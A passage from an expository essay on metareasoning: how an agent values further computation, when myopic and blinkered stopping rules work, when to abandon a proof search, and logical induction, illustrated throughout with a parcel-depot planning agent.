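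Another approach is to keep one or two levels of metareasoning and make the top one very cheap. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into three parts:

*t* = *t<sub>e</sub>* + *t<sub>m</sub>* + *t<sub>mm</sub>*

The agent spends *t<sub>e</sub>* solving the problem, *t<sub>m</sub>* planning how to solve it, and *t<sub>mm</sub>* deciding how to divide its time between the two. Working out a formula for that division in advance keeps *t<sub>mm</sub>* small and constant, because the agent only has to put in a few numbers.

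In one of their models, the value of an answer after *t<sub>e</sub>* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt<sub>e</sub>*</sup>, where *k* measures how quickly the answer improves. Delay costs *c* per second. The agent should stop when another moment of work would improve the answer by exactly as much as the delay costs, which happens at

*t<sub>e</sub>* = −ln(*c*/*k*)/*k*

If *k* is 0.1 and the cost of delay, *c*, is 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds. If *c* doubles, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and its expected value after subtracting the cost of delay falls from 0.23 to 0.02.

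Planning can make the later work faster. Suppose the agent wants an answer worth 0.9, and each second of planning raises *k* by 0.05 from a starting value of 0.1. Without planning, it needs about 23 seconds. The fastest split is about 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 seconds of work, which together take about half as long. If *k* started at 0.34 or more, the agent should skip planning.

Horvitz and Breese can stop the regress because they assume the agent knows how fast its answers improve and how much planning will help. The formula for *t<sub>e</sub>* also requires smooth improvement, so it doesn't suit proof search.

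Economists face a related problem when they model people who don't always choose the best action. They might assume that people choose the best decision procedure, given the effort each one takes. But if finding the best action is too hard, finding the best procedure could be too hard as well. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether an economist can make this assumption without contradiction.

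In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or choose an option that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person has all the information needed to find the answer, but may not be able to work it out. A complete model must therefore include the option of doing some calculation first. The person may also be unsure how hard the calculation is, so the model must include ways of finding that out, and then ways of choosing among those.

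Lipman proves that this process reaches a fixed point, a set of options that includes every way the person could reduce their uncertainty about any option in the set. In general, reaching it takes more steps than there are whole numbers. The economist, not the person in the model, carries out this construction. Once it is complete, the economist can assume that the person chooses whatever seems best to them, even if they are badly mistaken.

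The result makes the economist's assumption consistent, but it doesn't give an agent a method for choosing. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the effort needed to solve each level rises rapidly while the benefits soon shrink. A model with infinitely many levels has little in common with the problem a real agent faces. This objection seems right for the depot agent, which needs to know whether to spend another minute on its list.

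### Who finds the best program, and for which problems?

Moving the optimisation to design time gives the designer a very hard problem. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Das argues that finding the best program will usually be intractable, and that proving it is the best may also be hard.

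Das also objects that the answer depends on the problems the designer expects. The best possible planner for 40 parcels a day may be useless in December, when there are 400. The choice is even harder when an agent has many jobs. Time spent improving one is taken from the others, so the best program for all of them together may not be the best for any one of them. Das still considers bounded optimality the right goal, but wants researchers to test programs on problems that are as realistic as possible.

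Learning can supply some of the missing information. Suppose an agent learns each decision procedure to within 0.02 of the best one with the same runtime, and estimates its quality to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is then at most 0.04 worse than the bounded-optimal one. With enough examples, the learning succeeds with high probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows the runtimes and how delay affects utility, and that problems keep coming from the same distribution.

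They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, to make the search for a program easier. A program meets it if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine. Both programs are judged by their worst results at each level of complexity. The designer then needs only a program that would be good enough on a faster machine, rather than the single best one. Designers can also build large programs of this kind out of smaller ones if they can work out how to divide a known amount of time among the parts.

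This answers the first objection well only if *k* is small. A program that needs a machine 10<sup>20</sup> times faster is no more use to the depot than Hutter's searches with their enormous constants, and Russell and Subramanian also make an exception for an enormous *k*. The universal program's *k* is only four. But the program only removes the need to know how utility depends on time. It still relies on the designer's assumptions about which problems the agent will face, so Das's second objection stands.

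A self-improving agent has a further difficulty because it is also one of its own designers. A human designer can spend a year looking for a better planner before the depot opens, but the agent has to look for one while the lists keep arriving, which leaves it less time to work on them. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent that learns, but has too little room for everything it needs, may never settle on one best program. It would have to plan for a shorter period and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". Each time, it would have to decide how long to look for the next program.

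## How is the value of one more step of thought calculated?

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's final decision, minus whatever the agent loses by running the computation. A computation can improve the decision only if its result might change which action the agent chooses.

Suppose the depot agent has to choose a route for one van. It estimates that the motorway is worth 60 and the coast road 50, so it would choose the motorway. It could first run a traffic simulation of the coast road, which has a one in four chance of raising that estimate to 74 and otherwise lowers it to 42. If the estimate rises, the agent gains 14 by switching to the coast road; otherwise it takes the motorway, as it would have done anyway. The simulation therefore adds 14 × 1/4 = 3.5 on average, and is worth running if it costs less than that.

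Another simulation might be equally likely to raise the estimate to 58 or lower it to 42. The agent would learn something about the coast road, but it would take the motorway in both cases, so the simulation would have no value.

In both cases, the possible new estimates average 50, the same as the old estimate. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect a simulation to raise its estimate of the coast road on average, because then its estimate should already be higher. The agent gains from the simulation only because it can change its choice after seeing the result.

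For the same reason, how much an agent learns from a computation is a poor guide to its value. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent that always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. For example, the agent might be able to find out either which of two similar streets is faster or whether a bridge is closed. Each street is equally likely to be faster, and choosing the slower one loses 0.01. The bridge has a 10 per cent chance of being closed, and sending a van there when it is closed loses 1. The answer about the streets contains about twice as much information, because the agent is already fairly sure the bridge is open. But it prevents an average loss of only 0.005, while the answer about the bridge prevents an average loss of 0.1.

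In *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, Matheson (1968) compared several ways of analysing a bidding problem by how much each would improve the decision, much as Good proposed for lines of play in chess.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives a medical example. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, she could have a cardiac arrest without immediate treatment. If she isn't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

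The computer calculates an upper and a lower bound on this probability and gradually narrows the gap between them. In one typical case, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. If the threshold is 0.3 and the bounds are 0.2 and 0.7, more computing could still change the recommendation. Once the lower bound passes 0.3, the computer should recommend the ventilator at once, even if the probability could still be 0.35 or 0.6. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that a bound could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete.

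### States, trials and stopping

Hay and colleagues describe deliberation as a decision problem of its own. The agent will eventually choose one of several options, and it can first run computations to learn more about them, such as simulated trials. The model has three parts:

- A state, *s*, is the list of results so far. At the start, the list is empty.
- Running another computation costs *c* and adds a result to the list.
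- Stopping pays μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), the expected utility of option *i* given the results so far, for whichever option has the highest. This is the agent's best current estimate.

If the agent runs *N* computations in all, its payoff is the best estimate at the end minus *cN*.

Let *V*(*s*) be the expected payoff from state *s* onwards if the agent makes the best possible choices about what to compute and when to stop. The value of a computation *x* is then

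VOC(*x*, *s*) = E[*V*(*s*′)] − max<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) − *c*

where *s*′ is the state after the computation and E is the average over its possible results. The agent should continue if any computation has a positive value, and otherwise stop.

The difficulty is that *V*(*s*′) depends on everything the agent might compute later. The myopic rule avoids this by assuming that the next computation will be the last:

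VOC<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *s*) = E[max<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*′)] − max<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) − *c*

For instance, if the first coast road simulation costs 2, this gives (1/4 × 74 + 3/4 × 60) − 60 − 2 = 1.5. The result is positive, so the agent should run the simulation.

### Why this is not a bandit problem

The model resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. This resemblance has influenced game-playing programs. UCT, a widely used method, treats the possible moves as slot machines when it decides which to simulate next.

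Hay and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the gambler pays for every bad pull with real money. If the depot agent tests a bad route with real vans, customers get their parcels late. If it tests the route in a simulation, it loses only computing time, and simulating a good route would have taken about as long. A method designed for bandits therefore too rarely investigates options that look bad. It also has no rule for when to stop, because bandit methods are designed for an endless series of pulls, while the depot agent has to stop simulating and send the van.

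Deliberation also differs from a standard kind of bandit problem in which the gambler can score each machine from its own record alone and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues use an example with three options to show that no such score for computations works in general. The first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option reduces the agent's net reward by 0.2.

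If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first, for an expected payoff of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should examine the second option first, for an expected payoff of 1.20 rather than 1.14. The best order changes even though the uncertain options are the same, because an agent that finds the second option is worth only 0.25 can now switch to a known option worth 1.

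### How long the best policy deliberates

Now suppose the depot agent has to choose a planner for tomorrow's list. The old planner finishes on time on 70 per cent of days. The agent knows nothing about the new one, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). A list finished on time is worth 1 and a late one 0. Before choosing, the agent can simulate days with the new planner, but each simulated day reduces the total value by *c*.

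One limit on deliberation is the value of perfect information, which is the agent's average gain from learning the truth about every option for free. There is a 70 per cent chance that the new planner is worse than the old one, in which case the agent would keep the old one and get 0.7. Otherwise, the new planner's success rate is 0.85 on average. With perfect information, the agent would therefore expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.745. Without it, the agent expects 0.7, so perfect information is worth 0.045.

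Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If *c* is 0.01 per simulated day, the depot agent should simulate no more than 4.5 days on average. The proof compares the best policy with stopping immediately. Deliberation can't improve the decision by more than perfect information would, so if the agent lost more than that on average by deliberating, it would do better to stop at once. The best policy therefore stops eventually with probability one.

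Even when the average number of steps of thought is limited, the number in a particular case may not be. In another example from Hay and colleagues, a known option succeeds half the time, and an uncertain one has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. If each trial uses few enough resources, the agent should continue whenever the two numbers differ by at most one.

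When the agent has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, the next two trials have a 4/9 chance of cancelling out. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but a success and a failure in either order have a probability of 2 × 2/3 × 1/3.) If the agent stops as soon as the difference reaches two, it has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of still being undecided after 20 trials. That chance shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero, so no number of trials is always enough. The agent may spend more on the decision than the decision is worth. This can still be the best policy, because the agent can't recover what it has already spent, and the next trial is worth as much as the first.

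### What the myopic rule can tell the agent

If another computation is worthwhile under the myopic rule, the best policy also continues, because running that one computation and then stopping is already better than stopping now. The reverse doesn't hold, because the myopic rule often stops too early. But Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy does stop if the myopic rule would stop in the present state and in every state the agent could reach from there.

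They use this result to limit the number of trials when an agent compares one uncertain option, with a uniform prior, to a known option worth λ. After *n* trials, one more trial improves the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). This amount shrinks as *n* grows, because a single result changes the estimate less when the agent already has many. Once it is no larger than *c*, the myopic rule stops and would also stop after any further results. The best policy therefore runs at most

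λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 ≤ 1/(4*c*) − 3

trials. If *c* is 0.01, that is at most 22 trials whatever the known option is worth, and at most 18 for the depot agent, whose known option is worth 0.7. The earlier example had no such limit because its uncertain option had only two possible success rates, so a single result changed the odds by the same factor however many trials had come before.

With a limit on the number of trials, the agent can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last possible trial. The state is the number of successes and failures so far, so with at most 22 trials there are 276 states. The work grows with the square of 1/*c*. If *c* is a tenth as large, there are about 31,000 states, which a computer can still handle easily.

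### When one more trial looks worthless

The depot's choice of planner shows how the myopic rule can go wrong. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the new planner starts at 0.5. One success raises the estimate to about 0.667, and one failure lowers it to about 0.333. Both are below 0.7, so the agent would keep the old planner whatever happened in the first trial. Under the myopic rule, the trial therefore has no value, and the agent stops without running it, however few resources it would use.

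But two successes would raise the estimate to 0.75, and the agent would switch, gaining 0.05. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, since after one success the agent expects another with probability 2/3. A plan to run two trials therefore improves the decision by 0.05/3 on average, or about 0.0167. The agent always runs the first trial but runs the second only if the first succeeds, so it runs 1.5 trials on average. The plan is worthwhile if 1.5*c* is less than 0.0167, so *c* must be below about 0.011.

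Planning for a third trial after two successes is better still. If the third trial fails, the estimate falls to 0.6 and the agent goes back to the old planner, so a lucky start is less likely to mislead it. This plan is worthwhile if *c* is below about 0.0136. At a cost of 0.01 per trial, the agent expects 0.7 if it stops immediately, 0.7017 if it plans for up to two trials and 0.7067 if it plans for up to three.

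The myopic rule loses little here, but the loss can be much larger when mistakes are serious. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues describe an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20. Each city starts with a 10 per cent chance of being badly hit, so the expected cost of not evacuating it is 2, and the manager would evacuate.

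The manager can simulate the tornado's effect on a city. With the prior that Callaway and colleagues use, one reassuring simulation lowers the risk to 5 per cent. The expected cost of staying is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as the cost of evacuating, so a single simulation gains nothing. A second reassuring simulation lowers the expected cost to 0.67. The chance of two reassuring results is 85.5 per cent, so planning to run two simulations saves about 0.29 per city on average. If simulations cost anything, a myopic manager, who considers only the next simulation, would evacuate every city without running one.

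The myopic rule is the best policy if computation has diminishing returns, that is, if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The two examples break this condition because the first trial adds nothing and the second adds something. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks that refine a decision in several steps. If later steps can help more than earlier ones, it may be worth continuing through a step that doesn't help.

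Many problems are close enough to diminishing returns for the myopic rule to be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the rule's assumption is "untenable in general", but they used the rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program easily beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions, although both evaluated positions the same way. Researchers still use one-step rules. For instance, *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the effects of possible actions and refines each prediction as long as the expected gain from one more update is large enough.

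### Looking further ahead at one option

Under the blinkered policy, which Hay and colleagues propose, the agent can plan many trials ahead but considers only one option at a time. For each option, it treats the best estimate among the others as a known value and finds the best plan that uses only trials of that option. It then runs the first trial of the most valuable of these plans, or stops if none is better than stopping. It repeats the process after each result.

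When the depot agent compares the old planner with the new one, only one option is uncertain, so the blinkered policy is also the best policy. With 25 uncertain planners, finding the best policy would mean considering every combination of 25 records. The blinkered policy requires solving only 25 separate problems, each with a few hundred states when *c* is 0.01. The agent can solve these problems in advance for a range of known values and look up the answers.

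The blinkered policy never continues when the best policy would stop, but it can still stop too early. For example, an agent might switch from one planner to another only if trials lowered its estimate of the first a little and also raised its estimate of the second. The blinkered policy considers only plans that test a single planner, so it leaves out the value of testing both.

Hay and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random problems with 25 options each, over a wide range of costs per trial. It did significantly better than the myopic rule and the other methods they tried, including bandit methods with a good stopping rule added. The myopic rule stopped improving as the cost per trial fell, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice.

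Callaway and colleagues compared several policies with the best possible one on smaller versions of the problem, with two to five options and at most 24 trials. The score was the expected reward minus the cost of the trials:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.6596 |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Always run every trial | 0.20 |

The blinkered policy got over 99 per cent of the best possible score, and the myopic rule got about 91 per cent. Running every trial was by far the worst, because the average includes settings where each trial subtracted a lot from the score.

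The blinkered policy requires each computation to concern only one option, but in planning a journey, a computation about one road may concern several routes. Callaway and colleagues adapted the policy to planning problems of this kind, where it scored 0.368 per step of the plan, compared with 0.307 for the myopic rule. A policy they trained on simulated problems scored 0.392. They didn't calculate the best possible policy for the larger problems because doing so would have taken much more than six hours.

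### Results in Go

In the board game Go, a program usually has no reliable prior for how good each move is. Hay and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit, valid for any prior, on the value of further simulations. Like the blinkered policy, this method considers many simulations of one move at a time. They added it to Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose which available move to simulate, while Pachi still used UCT to simulate the rest of each game.

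The modified program stopped simulating when the upper limit, averaged over the remaining simulations, fell below 10<sup>−6</sup>. It saved any unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, it won 64 per cent of its games against the original UCT version when both had a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher allowances. With too few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with a large number, the saved simulations did little to improve later moves.

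### What the agent has to know already

The calculations assume that the agent knows how much value to subtract for each computation. In Go, there is no obvious way to set this amount relative to the value of a better move, so Hay and colleagues had to find a good stopping threshold by playing test games. Their model also subtracts the same *c* for every step. A designer can add a deadline by including the time used so far in the state, but then the agent has to know the deadline or assign a probability to each possible one. Tuisov excludes cases in which the agent's actions change the world while it deliberates, as they do when the depot agent sends out vans between trials.

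The agent also needs a prior. Suppose the depot agent starts out as sceptical of the new planner as if it had already seen eight failures and no successes. Its estimate is then 0.1 instead of 0.5, and it would need 21 successes in a row instead of two before switching. It will probably never test the planner, even if the planner is excellent. The formula can't correct this, because the agent uses the same prior to calculate what a test is worth.

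Finally, neither formula includes the time needed to work out the value of a computation, which is the first step in the regress of thinking about how long to think. Callaway and colleagues measured this time for their trained policy in the tornado example, where the manager has 24 hours and each simulation takes at least 15 minutes. Choosing the next simulation took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30. Even when much more time was allowed for choosing, the manager lost time for at most one simulation, and made better decisions than by dividing the simulations equally among the cities. But if each simulation took only a millisecond, a manager with 30 cities would spend three quarters of the time choosing what to simulate.

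## When should an agent give up on finding a proof?

An agent should give up on a proof when the expected gain from searching further is worth less than the time it would take. The agent can't use the myopic rule to find that point, because one more step of a proof almost never changes what it does. If a proof needs 40 lemmas (intermediate theorems), the depot agent can't install its new planner until it has proved all of them. Under the myopic rule, each of the first 39 takes time and is worth nothing, so the agent never starts, and it would stop at once if it were already halfway through.

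The agent has to evaluate a longer stretch of searching as a single plan. To do this, it needs to estimate the chance that there is a proof to find and, if there is, the chance that it will find the proof by any given time.

### What fifty fruitless hours tell the agent

Suppose there is an even chance that a proof exists, and that if it does, the search is equally likely to find it at any time in the next 100 hours. Of 200 such searches, 100 would have a proof to find, and one of these would succeed every hour. After 50 hours, 50 would have succeeded and 150 would still be running, of which only 50 would ever succeed. So for an agent that has found nothing by then, the chance that a proof exists has fallen from a half to a third. After *t* fruitless hours, it is (100 − *t*)/(200 − *t*).

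But the chance of success in the next hour has risen from 1 in 200 to 1 in 150, because there are fewer hours left in which the proof could be found. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern with a lost letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33 per cent, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10 per cent to 33 per cent.

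The gain from another hour depends on the chance of success in that hour. If a proof is worth 160 and each hour of searching costs 1, the agent's position changes like this:

| Fruitless hours | Chance that a proof exists | Chance of finding it in the next hour | Expected gain from the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% | 0.80 |
| 25 | 43% | 0.57% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% | 1.07 |
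| 75 | 20% | 0.80% | 1.28 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.58 |

The first hour of searching loses more than it gains on average, so a rule that looks only one hour ahead would reject the search. But a plan to search for up to 100 hours is worth making. It has an even chance of gaining 160, which is 80 on average, and it takes 75 hours on average. If each hour subtracts 1, the agent comes out 5 ahead on average. After 50 fruitless hours, the agent is less confident of finding a proof, but it has more reason to continue than it had to start, because the rest of the plan is worth about 12.

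Under these assumptions, an agent that was right to start should continue for the full 100 hours. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) reports a similar result in an economic model where a researcher chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the researcher should continue until it succeeds, which may never happen.

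This advice holds only if the proof's value stays the same. Usually it falls, because a faster planner that arrives later has less time to be useful. Suppose the new planner would gain 1 per hour until the depot replaces the whole system, 150 hours after the search begins, and that the agent loses 0.7 for each hour it searches. The expected gain from another hour of searching starts at about 0.75 and drops to about 0.67 after 50 hours. It falls below 0.7 after about 33 hours, so the agent should give up then.

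### Most proofs come early or not at all

The even spread over 100 hours is also unrealistic. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) reports tests of two widely used automatic solvers, Z3 and CVC5, on about 1,000 logical problems, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. Z3 solved 141 and CVC5 solved 321, both averaging about 0.8 seconds per solved problem. On the others, they often ran until the limit. If one of these solvers has been running for a minute, there is little point in waiting another 19.

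Another method may still be worth trying. When a language model guided the same two solvers, they solved 701 and 659 of the problems, taking about 76 seconds on average. The agent should therefore estimate separately how likely it is that a proof exists and how likely this particular searcher is to find it.

Provers based on language models show a similar slowdown. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a prover solved 48 problems with up to 32 attempts at each, 59 with up to 64, and 93 with up to 2,048. Each of the first 32 attempts added 1.5 solved problems on average, while each of the last 1,984 added about 0.017.

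With a pattern like this, a fruitless search is much stronger evidence that no proof exists. Suppose there is still an even chance that a proof exists, but 80 per cent of successful searches finish within ten hours and the rest are spread evenly over the next 90. After ten fruitless hours, the chance that a proof exists is 17 per cent, compared with 47 per cent under the even spread. If the proof is worth 160, the next hour of searching gains only 0.3 on average. Even searching to the end gains about 27 and loses about 82. The agent should therefore search for ten hours and then stop.

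An agent would have to learn which pattern applies to its own prover, and this is hardest for difficult problems. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) measured the running times of Z3 and CVC5 on 60,000 altered versions of logical queries and found that the times varied more for harder queries.

### Belief in a statement before the search is over

Some provers can measure how much of the search they have completed. In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, Horvitz and Klein (1995) use one of these provers to calculate, before it has finished, how likely a statement is to be true.

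Their prover uses the matrix method, which looks for a counterexample. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, it assumes the premises and the negation of the conclusion, and writes them as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", at least one of which must be true. The prover then tries to pick one alternative from every clause without picking both a proposition and its negation. A complete set of picks is called a path. A path with no contradiction is open, and describes a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If every path contains a contradiction, the conclusion follows.

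With 20 clauses of three alternatives each, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, paths. If the prover finds a contradiction at the fifth clause, it can rule out all 14 million paths that begin with those five choices without checking each one. By adding up the paths it has ruled out, it can calculate at any point what fraction of the search is done.

Let *p* be the chance that the conclusion follows, before the search begins. Let *q* be the chance that the prover would have got this far without finding an open path if the conclusion did not follow. If the conclusion does follow, there is no open path to find, so the prover is certain to get this far. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the conclusion follows as

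*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*))

Horvitz and Klein estimated *p* and *q* by running the prover on 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three alternatives. The conclusion followed in 30 per cent of them, so *p* was 0.3. For the rest, they plotted the chance of having found an open path against the fraction of the search completed. After 40 per cent of the search, the prover had found one in 80 per cent of these cases, so *q* was 0.2. If it had found none by then, the chance that the conclusion followed was 0.68.

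If each false case had a single open path that could be anywhere, *q* would have been 0.6 and the chance that the conclusion followed only 0.42. The real curve rose faster because most false cases have many open paths, and the prover needs to find only one. It rose faster still when the prover first sorted the alternatives within each clause, because this better search method made the same amount of fruitless searching more informative. At the same point, *q* was then 0.08 and the chance that the conclusion followed was 0.84.

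These problems were very easy because they used only four propositions, and a computer could have checked all 16 combinations of true and false in an instant. The calculation is still useful as a model, but it needs a search space of known size. Horvitz and Klein explain that in first-order logic, which can make statements about every object of some kind, the space can keep growing while the prover works. The agent then can't tell what fraction it has covered. A Gödel machine's target theorem needs at least first-order logic.

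In this experiment, finding nothing made the statement more likely, while in the 100-hour example it made a proof less likely, because the searchers were looking for different things. An agent can look for both at once. The depot agent might search for a proof that its new planner always returns the same routes as the old one for lists of up to 500 parcels, and also for a list on which they differ. One of the two must exist. Suppose they are equally likely at the start, and that a day's work has a 50 per cent chance of finding the proof if there is one, but a 90 per cent chance of finding a counterexample if there is one. If the day produces neither, the chance that the planners always agree rises from 50 per cent to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83 per cent, even though the agent has failed to find a proof.

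### Acting now or searching on

Horvitz and Klein calculate the probability at which an agent should switch from one action to another. They leave the utilities as symbols, so the numbers here are invented. The depot agent gains nothing by keeping its old planner. If it installs the new one, it gains 10 if the planner is correct and loses 30 if it isn't. The threshold for installing the new planner is therefore a 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75 probability that it is correct. After 40 per cent of the search, an agent with the unsorted prover puts that probability at 0.68 and should keep the old planner if it has to act now. An agent with the sorted prover puts it at 0.84 and should install the new one.

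The agent may also be able to delay. Under the myopic rule, it has no reason to do so at a belief of 0.68, because it will keep the old planner whether the next path is open or closed. An open path would show that the new planner is faulty, and a closed one would raise the agent's belief only slightly, leaving it below 0.75. At 0.84, the agent is about to install the new planner, so the next path has some value under the myopic rule because finding it open would save the agent from losing 30.

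An agent behind a proof gate is always in the same position as the one at 0.68, because no single step before the last can change its decision. Horvitz and Klein give a second formula for valuing a longer search, which covers any number of further paths. It adds up the chances of finding a counterexample at each point, and the value of the best action if none is found.

Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.68 searches until *q* has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. It has an 84 per cent chance of reaching that point without finding a counterexample. Its belief will then be 0.81, which is enough to install the planner. Before accounting for delay, this plan is worth about 2.0, and finishing the search is worth about 6.8. If delay reduces these values by 1 and 6 respectively, the agent does best to follow the shorter plan and install the planner without a complete proof, which a proof gate would forbid.

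### Can an agent predict whether its prover will succeed?

Modern provers rarely have a measure of what fraction of a search they have completed, but other programs can try to estimate it. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict how many steps remain in an unfinished Lean proof. It was right 75.8 per cent of the time by their measure, with an average error of 3.15 steps. When the model was given only what was left to prove, without the earlier steps, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent and the average error rose to 5.08 steps.

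George and colleagues took all their examples from successful proofs, so their model would predict some number of remaining steps even for a statement with no proof. It also predicts steps rather than hours, and the prover may need a long time to find one difficult step.

*FVSpec* (2026) tests how well a language model can predict whether an AI agent will be able to prove a theorem. The theorems come from tests of real software. Three stronger models tried 100 theorems that the first model had labelled easy and 100 it had labelled hard. On average they proved 70 per cent of the easy ones and 49 per cent of the hard ones. The predictions were therefore right about 60.5 per cent of the time on this sample, compared with 59.5 per cent for predicting success every time. A "hard" label should only lower an agent's confidence from about 60 per cent to about 49.

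A search also produces evidence about whether it will succeed. The prover in *VERITAS* (2026) returns to theorems that a language model has already failed to prove, and builds on the failed attempts. It expanded about 1.5 partial proofs on average for the theorems it went on to solve and about 3.7 for the others, so it tended to succeed early if it succeeded at all. With one of the two language models tested, 16 of the 37 proofs it found this way continued from a point that an earlier attempt had reached, and with the other, 23 of 53 did. An agent that gives up on one attempt should therefore keep the parts that worked.

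Giving up on an attempt is a smaller decision than giving up on the theorem, and provers already have rules for it. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover that repairs a failed proof until it stops making progress, then starts afresh. If it restarted too soon, it abandoned proofs it could have repaired, and if it restarted too late, it wasted calls to the language model on stalled attempts. It did best when the limit was a quarter of the budget, proving 60 per cent of the theorems.

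A prover can also give up too easily. *h1* (2026) uses a language model to write notes on earlier attempts for the prover to read. The model is instructed to leave out any remark that a problem is too difficult or still open, because the prover takes such remarks as fact and stops. This suits a prover that is meant to prove every theorem it is given and is allowed almost unlimited attempts. If an agent is certain that a proof exists, no number of failures should change its mind, but the depot agent can't be certain that proofs about its own rewrites exist.

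### Beliefs with guarantees

All these estimates rely on experience with similar problems. A more ambitious approach is to look for a general method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. It requires an agent to be at least as sure of a statement's logical consequences as it is of the statement itself, so the agent must be at least as sure of every theorem it hasn't proved yet as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

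*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. A theorem prover slowly produces theorems as trading goes on. A logical inductor is any method of setting each day's prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

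For example, if "the new planner always finishes" costs 30 cents and "the new planner does not always finish" costs 40 cents, a trader who knows nothing about planners can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of getting $1. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could profit forever, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

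The algorithm can recognise patterns well before the prover confirms them. If an efficient program can list an infinite sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if the prover doesn't find its proof until much later. In principle, an agent could become confident in a family of rewrites that are correct for the same reason.

But the guarantee only covers the long run. Someone could change the prices on the first million days to anything, and the method would still be a logical inductor. Nor can any program calculate how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1. If one could, the agent could wait until the calculated day and conclude that a statement has no proof if its price was still low. The agent could then determine whether each statement is provable, which no program can do for every statement.

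Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and that there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on one statement, such as a claim about a new planner that an agent needs to check by 9:00. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computing a reasoner needs for a given task.

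Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider decisions instead of probabilities. Their agent faces a series of decisions and uses an auction to choose between hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.

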